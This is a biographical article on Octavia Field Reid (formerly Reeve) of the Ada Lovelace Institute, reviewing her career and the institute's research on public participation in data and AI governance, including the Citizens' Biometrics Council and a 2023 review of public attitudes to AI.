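# Octavia Field Reid: Career and Public Participation Research at the Ada Lovelace Institute

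## Who is Octavia Field Reid, and what is known of her education and career?

Octavia Field Reid researches how the public can take part in decisions about data and artificial intelligence (AI). She is Associate Director (Public Participation & Research Practice) at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research institute that studies how data and AI affect people and society. She leads a team for each of the two areas in her title. Public participation means involving the public in research or decisions so that they have some influence on the result. Research practice is the institute's term for linking research design to strategy, planning, publication, impact and evaluation.

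Field Reid's earlier work, most of it joint, appeared under the name Octavia Reeve. Hardly anyone has written about her individually. Public information about her career comes from a short staff profile, a handful of credits and the membership lists of outside bodies. These sources show her current post and her degrees, but not her working life before October 2019.

### The institute and its research with the public

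The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018. Reema Patel, who later led the institute's research on public deliberation, joined the foundation that year as part of the founding team, according to Response-ability.tech's *Reema Patel*. The foundation described the institute in *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute* as "an independent research and deliberative body" with a mission to make data and AI work for people and society. The foundation also chose later board members, including Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh. The Edinburgh Futures Institute reported her appointment in *Centre for Technomoral Futures Director is new Ada Lovelace Institute Oversight Board*.

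The Ada Lovelace Institute planned from the start to do research with the public. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023), a review of existing studies, restated the institute's founding principle that discussions and decisions about AI are not legitimate without the views and experiences of the people the technology affects most. How much weight those views carry depends on the method used to gather them.

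Public attitudes research uses surveys, interviews and focus groups to record what people think, without giving them a part in the decision. In a deliberative process, such as a citizens' jury, a diverse group learns about an issue, discusses it and reaches recommendations. In co-designed research, researchers and the people the research concerns shape the questions and methods together.

A table in the review compares these methods by the evidence they yield and how much say they give participants. A representative survey can measure how widely people hold a view, track it over time and compare groups, but it shows little of the reasoning behind their answers. Interviews and focus groups bring out why people think as they do and which trade-offs they would accept. Field Reid and colleagues class all of these as consultation, in which the researcher writes the questions and participants have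 no role beyond answering them.

Deliberation and co-design can reach the table's higher levels, "involve", "collaborate" and "empower", but neither does so automatically. A citizens' jury may hear experts for days and produce careful recommendations, but its members have little power if no decision-maker has undertaken to act on them. Whether co-design reaches these levels depends on how far researchers really share control and whether the work then affects a decision. Co-design also gives participants influence earlier, since they can help decide which problem the research should address, while survey respondents and jurors are usually given a problem that has already been chosen.

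### Names and education

The 2023 review is also the best evidence that Octavia Reeve and Octavia Field Reid are the same person. Its byline on the institute's website lists Octavia Field Reid, Anna Colom and Roshni Modhvadia, while its acknowledgements list the co-authors as Colom, Modhvadia and Octavia Reeve. The other two names match, so Reeve and Field Reid must be the same author. Most likely, the institute updated the byline at some point and left the text unchanged.

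The review came out on 26 October 2023. By 8 February 2025 she was using the newer name. The agenda of the Participatory AI Research & Practice Symposium, held in Paris just before an international AI summit, lists "Octavia Field-Reid" as chair of the plenary session on participatory AI governance. She probably changed her name between those two dates. Her earlier work appears under Reeve, and her later work may appear with or without the hyphen.

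Her Ada Lovelace Institute profile lists an MA in Digital Media Culture and an MSc in Social Research, but not the universities or years. Both subjects fit her later work. An MSc in social research normally trains students in methods that the institute uses with the public, such as surveys and interviews.

The profile also describes her as a PhD candidate in Science and Technology Studies at University College London (UCL). Scholars in that field study how science and technology develop within society, and how institutions and the public respond to them. She specialises in technology governance and corporate law. Corporate law, which covers how companies are set up and run and to whom their directors answer, is some distance from citizens' juries and opinion surveys. The two may be connected because companies build most AI systems, so company law affects who controls the technology. This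 is a guess based on the subject area, as the profile doesn't give a thesis title or summary.

There is no start date either. "Candidate" means she had not completed the doctorate when the institute last edited the profile, and there is no public sign that she has completed it since. The 2023 acknowledgements also suggest she had not completed it by then, since they give Colom the title "Dr" and Reeve no title.

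### Career at the institute

The earliest dated record of her at the institute is a credit on A.D.A. (the Algorithms, Data and AI Bot), a small chatbot for Ada Lovelace Day on 8 October 2019. The day celebrates women in science and mathematics. Like the institute, it is named after Ada Lovelace (1815–52), who wrote about programming a century before modern computers existed. The chatbot used no cookies or tracking and kept no record of what visitors typed, which suited an institute concerned with the use of people's data.

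The Ada Lovelace Institute's *About A.D.A* (2019) names six co-creators along with the wider staff. Akil Benjamin, Alex Fefegha and Beverley Benjamin were from COMUZI, the institute's partner on the project, and Jenny Brennan, Aidan Peppin and Octavia Reeve were from the institute. The credits don't specify their individual roles or job titles, so Reeve may have written the script, managed the project or done something else. They do show that she was working with the institute's staff by October 2019, the year after its founding.

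A year later, on 12 October 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute published *What does Ada Lovelace mean to you?*, a blog post in which six women who work in computing talk about their careers. Wendy Hall, who then chaired the institute, recalls that a university turned her down for a mathematics post in 1977 because she was a woman. She also describes Microcosm, a system for linking documents that her team had running in 1989, a year before the first website. The other five are Brennan, of the A.D.A. team, a doctoral student in information security, a product manager working on disinformation, a newspaper data editor and a software developer.

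The post has no byline, but Field Reid's profile lists it under "featured work". That heading leaves unclear whether she conducted the interviews, edited them or commissioned the piece. The text doesn't settle this either, because the women speak in the first person throughout and the questions have been cut. Both of these early items are public communication about the institute's namesake rather than research. No source states what her job was in 2019 or 2020, and two items are too few to establish that she started on the editorial side and moved into research later.

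Her first documented job title is "Associate Director (Impact & research practice)". It appears on an undated page of the research programme Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), which lists her as Octavia Reeve, a member of a working group on public participation. Because the page uses her earlier surname, this title very probably came before her present one, which has "Public Participation" in place of "Impact". The change does not necessarily mean that she had only just taken up public participation. She was already in a group planning public dialogue on AI when she held the earlier title, and her current profile still lists impact among her responsibilities.

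The dates when she became an associate director and when her title changed are undocumented. There is no public sign that she changed posts again up to December 2026.

### Advisory roles

Field Reid also advises two British research bodies. One is the Digital Good Network, which studies how digital technology can benefit society and the economy. The University of Sheffield hosts the network, and a consortium of researchers and other partners leads it. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Britain's main public funder of social science, provided £4 million. The network's plans included a Digital Good Index, a tool for judging whether digital innovations lead to good outcomes for society.

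She belongs to the network's College of Experts. The clearest description of the role comes from a notice about another member, the Australian professor Jean Burgess. Dela Cruz (2022) wrote in *Prof Jean Burgess to join College of Experts* that Burgess would give strategic advice and support the growth of the network, whose three themes are equity, sustainability and resilience. Field Reid's duties are presumably similar. The date she joined is not public.

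People in this field tend to meet on several bodies. Helen Kennedy, the network's director, sat with Reeve on the RAi UK working group. Patel, from the institute's founding team, had become the network's policy lead by October 2023 and commented on a draft of the review that Field Reid and colleagues published that month. Field Reid's memberships are therefore good evidence of her standing among British specialists in public participation, but weaker evidence of how well people outside that circle know her work.

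The other body is Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme that opens up "smart data" for research in the public interest. Smart data is the data that people generate when they use digital services and devices. Her own profile lists her as a member of the programme's "public engagement advisory board". *The public*, the programme's web page about its work with citizens, uses the name "public engagement oversight group", which is almost certainly the same body. Alison Park of the ESRC chairs the group. Its 18 other members include staff of the media regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and people from consumer organisations, universities and the technology industry.

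In autumn 2024 the programme held its first public dialogue, a series of deliberative workshops over four weeks with 72 people in Belfast, Gateshead, Inverness, London and Newport. At first, participants knew little about smart data research, and some were sceptical. They grew more enthusiastic as they learned what it might achieve, and less worried about security when they heard about existing safeguards. They remained wary of the private sector's motives, though less so where public benefit clearly came first. They wanted a say in the programme's priorities and in what counts as public benefit, but were more willing to leave technical questions to experts. A one-off survey could have recorded the initial scepticism, but not how it changed as people learned more.

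Smart Data Research UK consulted people before it commissioned its core data services so that their answers could still affect the design. The May 2025 report lists Field Reid in its acknowledgements with other members of the group, which places her among the project's advisers. The research company Thinks Insight & Strategy ran the workshops, with support from Sciencewise, which specialises in public dialogue.

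## What work does she lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute?

Field Reid leads two teams at the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Research Practice team works on studies from design to evaluation, according to her Institute profile. This means asking at the outset what a study is for and who could act on it, then checking later whether it made any difference. The Public Participation Research team provides evidence from the public. A senior researcher who works across both areas designs, develops and oversees its participation projects, with a qualitative focus, according to the Institute.

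The participation team's web page, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public Participation & Research*, sets out four objectives:

- to make sure that the evidence behind data and AI policy includes people's views and experiences
- to amplify the voices of excluded, minoritised and underrepresented groups
- to use the institute's independence to build collaborations and partnerships
- to work with decision-makers who are committed to public engagement and to responding to its outcomes.

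The last of these requires partners to respond to recommendations, though they can reject one if they explain why. This guards against participation washing, which means consulting the public for show when the decision has effectively been made. The institute admits that policymakers and companies sometimes hesitate to take the results of such exercises seriously.

Before Field Reid, other people led much of the work now associated with her area. Reema Patel, as an associate director, led the institute's research on public attitudes and public deliberation and its engagement work on health and social inequalities, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Aidan Peppin, as Public Participation & Research Lead, led work on the Citizens' Biometrics Council, a public deliberation the institute ran in 2020, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Aidan Peppin, Public Participation & Research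 Lead, Ada Lovelace Institute*.

### Involving people in decisions about data

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) is a framework for giving people a say over data that affects them. Data stewardship means collecting, managing and using data responsibly, in a way that protects people's rights and lets them take part. The framework draws on more than 100 case studies and on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks forms of participation by the power they give people. The framework's five levels are inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower.

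Informing is a one-way flow of information from the organisation to the people affected. Helsinki and Amsterdam, for example, publish registers of the algorithms their public services use, so that any resident can look up what a system does. In 2021 it was still unclear whether people without technical training could audit a system this way.

Consulting means asking people for their views. CityVerve, a two-year project that installed networked sensors around Manchester, drew 1,000 people to workshops and reached another 11,300 through art and performance. Consultation often fails because nobody connects what people said to what the organisation decides. It can then lend legitimacy to a decision that would have gone ahead anyway.

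When people are involved in a decision, they learn about the issue and then give advice. The Danish Board of Technology held conferences at which citizens wrote reports with the help of experts and sent them to parliament. Citizens advised against spending public money on food irradiation and genetic modification, and parliament endorsed both recommendations. The board had a statutory duty to inform citizens and politicians about new technology, but it was still abolished in 2011.

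Collaboration lets people negotiate terms with whoever holds the data. The institute's example is UK Biobank, a medical database to which 500,000 volunteers have given samples and health information. It is an awkward fit because the right to join, or to withdraw at any time, gives volunteers no say over which researchers use the data.

At the top level, people make the decisions themselves. Salus Coop, a data cooperative that members of the public founded in Barcelona in 2017, worked with citizens to write a licence for health data. Only non-commercial health research may use the data, which must be anonymous, and the results must be free to read. Donors can cancel or change access whenever they like. But members need time and knowledge to take part, which shuts some people out. A cooperative also cannot offer shares to investors, so it usually needs grants to get started.

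Field Reid has no credit in the 2021 report. Patel was its lead author, and Peppin, Valentina Pavel, Jenny Brennan, Imogen Parker and Cansu Safak contributed. The British government's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools explainers* recommends the report as a resource on communicating with the public, and a literature review, *Facing the ambiguities of participation in data driven projects*, cites it for its practical, case-by-case approach.

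Field Reid's profile lists a later project with a similar name and the review it produced. *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship* (Field Reid and Modhvadia, 2024) surveyed developments in the field since the earlier work. It is her clearest individual credit in this area because she is the first of only two authors. Patel, by then at the Digital Good Network, was the programme's principal investigator and wrote the foreword. The Liverpool City Region Civic Data Cooperative was the third partner.

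The byline reads "Octavia Field Reid (formerly Reeve)", which confirms that the two names belong to one person. An institute report of June 2024 still credits her as Reeve, but Davies (2024), in *DataConnect24*, lists her as Field Reid, chair of a panel on the same subject that September. She most likely changed her name that summer.

Field Reid and Modhvadia analysed legal and participatory mechanisms, searched databases for current practice and interviewed experts. They found participation most developed in health, which is heavily regulated and has a long tradition of patient involvement. Most of the examples they found were data trusts, in which trustees manage data on other people's behalf.

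Their findings also complicate the five-level framework. More participation does not always bring more power, because some organisations depend on donated data but give donors little control over its use. It also does not guarantee inclusion, since the people with the time and confidence to take part may not be the people the data affects most.

Another of the programme's questions was how effective the various mechanisms are. The review left that to a later project and concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to tell whether the field's hopes were realistic. It took a neutral stance and made no specific recommendations to policymakers. It also acknowledged that English-language work and organisations from white-majority countries were overrepresented in its findings, partly because of its methods.

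### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

The Citizens' Biometrics Council is an example of deliberation in practice. Biometric technologies identify people by physical traits such as their face, voice or fingerprints. In 2019 the institute called for a moratorium on facial recognition, and its survey that year found that most people wanted tighter limits on the technology. The institute set up the Council to find out what members of the public would think once they knew more.

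According to *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021), a recruitment agency chose the Council's members from around Bristol and Manchester to give a mix of ages, ethnicities, incomes and attitudes to data, among other things. The institute aimed for 60 members and ended with 50, after the pandemic forced some to withdraw. It paid members for their time. Separate groups of ethnic minority, LGBTQI+ and disabled people helped shape the agenda, and at least one person from each group also sat on the Council.

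Members spent 60 hours in workshops between February and October 2020, at first in person and later on Zoom. They read evidence, questioned speakers and discussed the issues in small groups with a facilitator. The speakers included the Metropolitan Police, technology companies, regulators and the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The members' task was to answer the question "What is or isn't ok when it comes to the use of biometric ..."

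Council members produced 30 recommendations, by the institute's count. Many called for new legislation, an independent regulator with real powers, and minimum standards that a technology must meet before deployment. The recommendations were not a consensus, because small groups wrote their own and the whole Council never had to agree on a single list. One set the required accuracy at 99% for police use and at least 95% elsewhere, while another set it at 100%.

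The institute already had a public position on facial recognition and researched the evidence and speakers that members heard, which could have tilted the outcome. It took precautions, including an outside evaluator and an oversight group with people from the police and industry. Members saw benefits in policing and fraud prevention and felt that the problem needed more than sweeping bans, so they did not simply adopt the institute's view.

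The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, later asked to hear from the Council again while it was drafting guidance on biometrics. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) covers the three online workshops held in November 2022, for which 30 of the 50 members returned. ICO staff presented their plans and answered questions. Members thought the regulator had taken strong steps towards meeting their earlier concerns, but doubted that its fines would deter very large companies. When asked whether binding rules or guidance mattered more, 25 of 29 members chose rules.

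Peppin was again the lead author. Field Reid signed the foreword as Octavia Reeve, associate director, so she held that rank by 18 August 2023. In it she welcomed official interest in such methods, but argued that people should also scrutinise how far the results inform policy. The foreword is her only named role in the Council's work, and neither report credits her with designing or running the workshops.

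By that test, the Council's influence on the ICO is real but hard to measure. The ICO's *Latest updates* (2024) names the Council among the sources that informed its biometrics work, and the institute's 2023 report quotes the regulator as saying that the sessions helped it frame what the law expects of organisations. The ICO published the first part of its guidance in February 2024. It says its formal consultation had drawn only 49 responses, most of them from employers, suppliers of biometric systems and trade bodies, so the Council gave it views that the consultation was unlikely to supply. None of these sources identifies a passage of the guidance that the ICO changed because of what members said.

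The evidence for wider influence is weaker. The Ada Lovelace Institute says the Council's findings helped influence Britain's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill and the EU's AI Act, but it doesn't identify a clause they affected in either. The Council's main demand went unmet for years. In May 2025, Britain still had only a patchwork of legislation on biometrics and no single law, according to a new study by the institute reported in Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*.

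### Data analytics in a London council

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024), another study on Field Reid's profile, looked at people who had to work with OneView, a data system that the London Borough of Barking & Dagenham had begun to use shortly before the pandemic. Laura Carter wrote the report, with "significant contributions" from Imogen Parker, Renate Samson and Octavia Reeve. Tom Walker, Jenny Brennan and Dan Artus had done the research four years earlier, so Reeve's credit is for work on the report, though it does not specify which parts.

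OneView, made by the company Xantura, combined the council's records on social care, housing, benefits, local taxes and schools. The study looked at three of its uses: summarising what different departments knew about a person, predicting who was at risk of events such as homelessness within the next 12 months, and sorting residents by their risk from COVID-19.

Between May and September 2020, the researchers held 97 one-to-one interviews, observed 14 online meetings and asked seven people to demonstrate how they used the council's data systems. They wanted to know how staff understood OneView and whether it helped them, so they did not test its models or assess its effects on residents.

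Staff found the COVID-19 tool useful. It had a narrow purpose, they could see which risk factors it used, and they knew what to do with the results. Most of the frontline staff interviewed about children's social care did not value the summaries and predictions. They could not see what the predictions were based on and doubted their accuracy. Almost no one interviewed at the council knew how the system defined its risk factors, and the researchers asked both the council and Xantura for the definitions but did not get them. Some staff also feared that families would lose trust in a social worker if they found out she knew sensitive things they had never told her.

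The researchers found no evidence that the summaries or predictions had improved services or residents' lives. This does not show that they didn't work, especially as the council was still developing its tools for evaluating them. Other research partly supported the social workers' doubts. In 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research initiative, tested predictive models with four local authorities. On average the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their warnings were wrong. Private suppliers replied that their own systems used a wider range of data.

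The study is limited to one council during a national emergency, and only 22 of the 97 interviews were with frontline staff. In October 2023, Xantura and EY, a consultancy involved in the project, withdrew their consent to take part. The institute then removed their employees' quotes and related analysis, including material on how the developers handled bias. By the time the report came out, the council had bought the platform again on a different basis and revised its approach to ethics. The council's chief executive, Fiona Taylor, wrote in the foreword that OneView had let staff contact thousands of vulnerable residents weeks before national data arrived.

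The institute recommended that other councils decide what would count as success before they buy such a system, and involve the staff and residents it will affect in setting those criteria. It also recommended that councils secure a contractual right to inspect the model and its data, which would help them answer the kind of question that staff in Barking & Dagenham could not.

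## What did her 2023 review find about public views of AI, and what did it argue?

*What do the public think about AI?* sets out a position more fully than any other publication with Field Reid's name on it. She wrote it with Roshni Modhvadia and Anna Colom, who was then the institute's public participation and research lead. The review doesn't specify who wrote which part. It summarises research on public opinion up to October 2023 and argues that governments should give the public a real role in decisions about AI.

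### The AI Safety Summit

Field Reid and colleagues wrote the review for policymakers. The Ada Lovelace Institute published it six days before the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 for governments, AI companies and researchers. The review was a response to what the institute calls limited engagement with civil society and public views.

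The UK Government disagreed that engagement had been limited. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its summary of the preparations, counts 24 events and describes "an ambitious and truly inclusive public dialogue". Most of the people it mentions came from business, universities, charities and investment firms. In *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*, published in City AM, a member of the House of Lords wrote that the only parts open to the public were question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn. Tech Monitor dates these sessions to 2 and 18 October.

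More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners complained in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the AI summit had marginalised the workers and communities that AI affects most (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*).

The Ada Lovelace Institute itself appears on the UK Government's list of confirmed summit attendees, and on the first day it signed the joint statement in its *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). The signatories acknowledged that they were "a limited few" and could not speak for all the communities concerned.

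Field Reid, still using the name Reeve, said of the review in Research Live's *Ada Lovelace Institute publishes AI evidence review* that governing AI "requires the meaningful involvement of people and communities, particularly those most affected". Two colleagues, Davies and Birtwistle (2023), had used almost the same words seven weeks earlier in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*. Her comment is therefore better evidence of the institute's position, which she shared, than of a view particular to her.

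### How the authors chose their evidence

This was a rapid review, which gives up some coverage for speed. A systematic review follows a set search plan and tries to find every relevant study. The authors searched online by keyword, added studies they received through professional contacts, and included the institute's own research. They kept studies whose methods they trusted and grouped the results by theme. They did not publish their criteria, so nobody else can repeat the selection exactly.

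The review covered 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative processes, six interview or focus group studies and one peer research study, in which people from the group being studied help do the research. The oldest dates from 2014, and most date from 2018 or later. Most of the evidence is British, and most of the rest comes from other English-speaking countries.

Many of the review's British percentages come from a single survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). More than 20 of the review's 185 notes cite it. The survey covered about 4,000 adults in late 2022. ChatGPT came out two weeks after the fieldwork began, so the answers mostly predate public experience of chatbots.

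### What people thought of AI in 2023

People's views of AI depended on how it was used. In the 2022 survey, 88% thought that software for detecting cancer risk from scans would be beneficial, the highest figure for any of the 17 uses. Even so, 56% worried that doctors would rely on it too heavily, and 47% worried that it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake.

People were more concerned about uses where AI might replace human judgement or contact. The table gives the balance of opinion on five uses of AI and the worry people chose most often for each.

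| Use of AI | Balance of opinion | Most common worry |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer risk | Benefits outweigh concerns | Too much reliance on the technology (56%) |
| Predicting loan repayment | Benefits outweigh concerns | Less account of individual circumstances (52%) |
| Robotic care assistants | Benefits outweigh concerns | Loss of human contact (78%) |
| Assessing welfare claims | Evenly balanced | Less account of individual circumstances (55%) |
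| Assessing job applicants | Concerns outweigh benefits | Too much reliance on the technology (64%) |

Field Reid and colleagues conclude that the public are concerned about AI in recruitment, loans and welfare. People had specific worries about all three, but recruitment was the only one where concern outweighed the benefits they expected. The review's summary emphasises the worries in these mixed findings more than the benefits. The welfare result is also tentative, since only 19% had heard of this use before the survey.

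Interviews and workshops help explain the numbers. Participants in one international study doubted that software could make allowances for a catastrophe in someone's life or decide to give a person a chance. A Finnish participant did not believe AI could know who was suitable for a job.

UKAuthority oversimplified these differences in a report headlined *Review conveys that public is neutral on AI*. That reading rests on a May 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), in which 32% of adults chose the midpoint when asked to rate AI's likely impact on the UK from 0 to 10. The review correctly calls this the most common answer, but about two-thirds of people did not choose it.

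The evidence on regulation is firmer. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% of people in the 2022 survey chose laws and regulations, and 59% chose a clear procedure for appealing to a human against an AI decision. The largest share, 41%, wanted an independent regulator to be responsible for safety. People aged 18 to 24 were more likely than people over 55 to choose the companies that develop AI (43% compared with 17%). Members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council and other deliberative groups also wanted independent oversight.

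People also wanted explanations. Only 10% of those surveyed thought that the most accurate decision mattered more than an explanation, and 31% wanted humans to make all the decisions and explain them. Yet one of the papers the review cites on this point, by Anne-Marie Nussberger and others, is titled *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. The review partly allows for this by saying that people's preference depends on how serious the decision is, how much judgement it takes and whether they could act on an explanation.

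The review drew on only one qualitative study of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind tools such as ChatGPT. Participants welcomed help with routine, low-risk work such as summarising data, but worried about errors, bias, job losses and the lack of "emotional intelligence" in difficult conversations. Because these were early reactions to the systems of 2023, they are not a guide to current opinion.

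### Does knowing more make people more worried?

Field Reid and her colleagues report that better-informed people are sometimes more concerned about AI. In the 2022 survey, graduates and people who felt informed about new technology were less likely to think that the benefits of facial recognition outweighed the concerns. Field Reid and her colleagues use such results to challenge a common assumption among promoters of technology that people object to it because they don't understand it.

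Their American example is weaker than it looks, because concern was higher and rose more among people who had heard less about AI. Among people who had heard a lot, the share who felt more concerned than excited rose by 16 points between December 2022 and August 2023, to 47%. The source of that figure, Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, gives a rise of 19 points, to 58%, among people who had heard only a little.

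In British data, people with more knowledge or education are more positive about AI in some cases and less positive in others. In a survey by BEIS (2022), then the UK's business department, 52% of people who knew at least a fair amount about AI felt positive about its increasing use, against 22% of those who knew little. But 41% of graduates opposed software that reviews CVs, compared with 17% of people with no qualifications. Graduates were also more likely to support AI in medical diagnosis.

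People who know more about AI seem to hold firmer opinions, for or against, partly because less-informed people more often answer "don't know". This still supports the review's practical point. A government that explains AI better may get more definite public views, but not necessarily more favourable ones.

### A broader meaning of "safety"

The summit focused on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models. Field Reid and her colleagues wanted "safety" to cover more. They argued that in medicine, air travel and food, the word refers to whatever lets people trust the whole system, and that AI is becoming part of everyday infrastructure in the same way.

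They took this argument from Davies and Birtwistle, who sort the harms of AI into four kinds. Accidents include self-driving car crashes, and misuse includes deliberate misinformation. Supply chain harms, such as poor working conditions, arise when the systems are made. Structural harms change society more widely, for example when a few companies gain too much power.

One reason for the broad definition is that risk depends on where people use a system as well as on how capable it is. A model far behind the frontier can do damage in a new setting if nobody has tested it there. Another reason is that harms fall unevenly. Sexual deepfakes mostly hurt women, for example, so officials and engineers may rank the dangers differently from the people exposed to them. If the ranking is partly a value judgement, technical experts cannot settle it alone, which supports the case for public participation.

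The review's evidence cannot show that the public share this definition because, as the review acknowledges, the studies did not necessarily ask about "safety". There was also a reasonable case for a narrower summit, since a country can regulate recruitment software by itself but dangers from the most powerful models may need international agreement. According to the UK Government, people at its preparatory events broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda, though they also raised others.

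Davies and Birtwistle called the extreme risks "speculative" in September 2023. This now looks dated because AI systems have become far more capable since then. Their broader argument, that testing before release and greater accountability for developers would help with many kinds of risk, doesn't depend on that judgement.

### The argument for participation

Field Reid and colleagues argue that surveys, though perhaps adequate for simple questions, are not enough for understanding public views of AI, which raises conflicts between values such as privacy, accuracy and fairness in many areas of life. Surveys record people's immediate reactions, usually through a choice of fixed answers. Respondents get no chance to question an expert, hear an opposing case or change their minds.

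Deliberation can change which benefits people see in a technology. In a public dialogue on health data for the NHS AI Lab, participants first saw benefits such as precision and lower costs, then recognised others, including faster diagnosis, after discussing case studies. The review does not conclude that deliberation should replace surveys, because a small group cannot show how common a view is in the population.

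Field Reid and colleagues warn against participation washing, a risk the institute had described in an earlier report, *Rethinking data* (2022), and say that participants may lose trust in the process if nobody seriously considers their contributions. They therefore want "consequential" processes, in which decision-makers commit to taking the results seriously and building them into policy, though they do not say that every recommendation should be binding.

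For examples, they turn mostly to other areas of policy:

- **Ireland** held deliberative processes that ended in policy change. On abortion, a citizens' assembly made recommendations before voters approved reform in a 2018 referendum.
- **Ostbelgien**, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has a permanent citizens' council that chooses subjects for citizens' assemblies. Parliament has to respond to their recommendations.
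- **Newham**, a London borough, set up a standing assembly of residents, so that participation did not depend on a new decision each time.
- **The Global Assembly** of 2021 brought together people from around the world to discuss the climate and ecological crisis. The authors see it as a possible precedent for a permanent citizens' body on AI.

The review names these models but gives little detail about how they worked, and none was set up to govern AI. They show that governments can connect deliberation to decisions. It is harder to tell whether the same arrangements would suit a fast-moving technology whose main developers are in a few countries, and the review does not answer that question.

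### How well does the argument hold up?

The review's claim that "the public want" a say in decisions about AI is weakly supported. All the evidence it cites for this comes from participants in deliberative or participatory studies, and none from a representative survey. People who agree to spend days discussing data policy may be keener on involvement than those who decline. Random invitations reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because people can still refuse.

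The authors partly address this by recommending linked events for groups that are less likely to attend. Those events would make participation more inclusive but would not show how many people want it. The authors could have made the safer claim that people who try deliberation tend to value it and ask for more. The case for participation would still hold, since it rests mainly on the legitimacy of decisions and only partly on public demand.

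The evidence is also largely Western, as the authors acknowledge. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, another non-systematic review, has a similar bias towards North America and Europe. Within Britain, the 2022 survey included too few people from ethnic minorities for their views to be reported reliably, but the institute's 2025 survey gave figures for Black and Asian people, as UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* reported.

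A more serious difficulty is that governments often ignore what citizens recommend. Independent evaluators found that the Global Assembly had become "a potential player in global climate governance" but had struggled to influence institutions. This criticism bears directly on the argument because the assembly is the closest model for the global AI body the authors have in mind. They reply that such assemblies need a direct connection to decision-making bodies. They concede that not every example has succeeded, and cite a lack of government commitment as one reason.

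The reply is stronger on the problem than on the solution, which depends on political will that reluctant governments lack. Ostbelgien's rule partly addresses this by requiring parliament to respond in public, which makes it harder to ignore a recommendation quietly. No comparable parliament exists at the global level.

A binding process would have the opposite problem, because it would give the decision to members of a citizens' assembly whom nobody elected, and who may no longer think like the wider public after weeks of expert evidence. One way to avoid this is to do what Ireland did on abortion, where the assembly made recommendations and the whole electorate voted on the final decision. But few questions about AI would justify a referendum, so elected politicians would normally have to decide.

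Online methods can involve more people than a citizens' jury. The article in City AM describes how Taiwan consulted the public and taxi unions in 2015 on how to regulate Uber and adopted some of their recommendations. It also describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an AI system. Participants agreed with some of the company's own principles and differed on others. Anthropic's experiment shares a weakness that Field Reid and colleagues identify in government consultations, because the organisation that asked the questions also decided what to do with the answers.

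## What did she contribute to the Public Voices in AI project and related work?

Public Voices in AI was a project on how to bring the public's views into AI research, development and policy. It ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with £850,000 from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, according to the University of Sheffield's *Public Voices in AI*. Helen Kennedy of the Digital Good Network led it, and Field Reid was a co-investigator, a senior researcher who shares responsibility for a project with its leader. Her clearest individual credit is as an author of the project's national survey.

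### How the partners divided the work

The Digital Good Network had four partners: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), UCL and Elgon Social Research, which Reema Patel directs. Susan Oman of the University of Sheffield led a review of existing evidence. Other teams surveyed the public and experts, wrote a framework for involving people in AI, and produced practical resources.

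The project also offered up to £195,000 for participatory work with groups that AI affects badly or that AI research overlooks. Applicants had three weeks to apply, a short time for a small community organisation.

Field Reid's institute ran the national survey with the Alan Turing Institute and studied what people in three communities understood by AI for the "public good", according to its *Public voices in AI*.

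Field Reid also sat on the Responsible AI UK working group on public participation. According to Responsible AI UK, the group's task was to choose subjects for public dialogue on AI, commission small studies and plan a larger participation initiative. Jack Stilgoe, a professor in the UCL department where Field Reid is a doctoral candidate, chaired the group. Four of the six members were on the Public Voices in AI team, and a fifth, Jeni Tennison, founded Connected by Data, which ran the project's public panel. Responsible AI UK funded the project, which may have grown out of the working group, though there is no direct evidence of this.

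### Problems with the existing evidence

Oman and her colleague Sara Cannizzaro examined 320 pieces of evidence about how people see AI. They recorded who did each piece of research, who paid for it and whom the researchers asked. Oman reports in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions* that researchers who were positive about AI tended to find that the public was positive too, while critics tended to find concern.

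She also describes "inclusion washing", in which researchers seek out a particular group to give the impression that it accepts a technology. Her example is a finding that Black women support AI in breast cancer diagnosis. The researchers had spoken only to Black women, and had worded the questions in a way that made that conclusion easy to reach.

The pattern doesn't prove that researchers' opinions distort their results, because enthusiasts and critics may ask about different technologies. But it applies to the Ada Lovelace Institute as much as to anyone. The institute argues for stronger regulation of AI, so the wording of its survey questions matters.

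### The public panel

The People's Advisory Panel had six members from around the UK who had all taken part in public engagement on AI before. They met on Zoom six times between July 2024 and February 2025, according to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*. At the first meeting they discussed which uses of AI the survey should ask about. At the second they considered which communities the proposed community projects covered and which they missed. In November they gave civil servants their views on early designs for the government's new digital centre.

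Oman's team took the panel's advice and turned the evidence review into a webtoon, a comic strip read on a screen. The panel's effect on the survey is harder to trace.

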